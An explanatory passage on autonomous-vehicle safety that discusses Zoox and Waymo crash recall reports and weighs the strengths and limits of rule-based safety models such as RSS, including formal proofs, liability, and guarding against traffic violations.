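- In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would keep going. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car had stopped to give way, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Assuming that the driver would yield would have been correct, and so would guarding against both possibilities.
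- In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have mispredicted how a vehicle in that position would move. The fault lay in predicting the pickup's motion rather than anybody's intent. It also shows how a fleet can repeat one car's mistake before engineers correct it.

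### Are rules reliable enough?

A regulator can read a rule and ask why a developer chose it, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network. An engineer can also prove what follows from the rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and converted the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

That proof doesn't cover sideways movement. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also points out that the original proposal expresses the motion of cars mathematically but not the logic of its rules, so nobody can formally derive what the rules imply. A designer who can read a rule may still not have foreseen all its consequences.

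Rules also help assign responsibility. The survey *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes a claim that an automated car bears no liability if it has checked its path against road users who obey every traffic law. But a definition of safety based on blame can leave out people who need protection. A car could hit someone crossing illegally without violating legal safety, even if it had plenty of room to stop. That collision would violate the fifth rule of RSS.

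Excluding actions by rule is only as safe as the rule is widely obeyed, and the crash reports do not measure how often people obey it. Even if only one pedestrian in 100,000 stepped out during the dangerous 0.8 seconds in the kerb example, a fleet that passed ten million people a year would face 100 such cases annually. With a likelihood threshold based on good data, the planner would at least still consider the violations that people commit often.

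A designer can loosen a rule so that the car also guards against some illegal behaviour, such as other drivers going 20 percent over the speed limit. This covers common violations and makes the car only modestly more cautious, but the driver in the Cruise crash was 60 percent over the limit. Guarding against every violation by pedestrians at the kerb would mean driving at 13 km/h.

A car can also rely on a rule but drive so that a violation does less harm. In the kerb example, a car doing 50 km/h could still be travelling at 37 km/h when it hit someone who stepped out. A car doing 30 km/h would hit them at 17 km/h at most.
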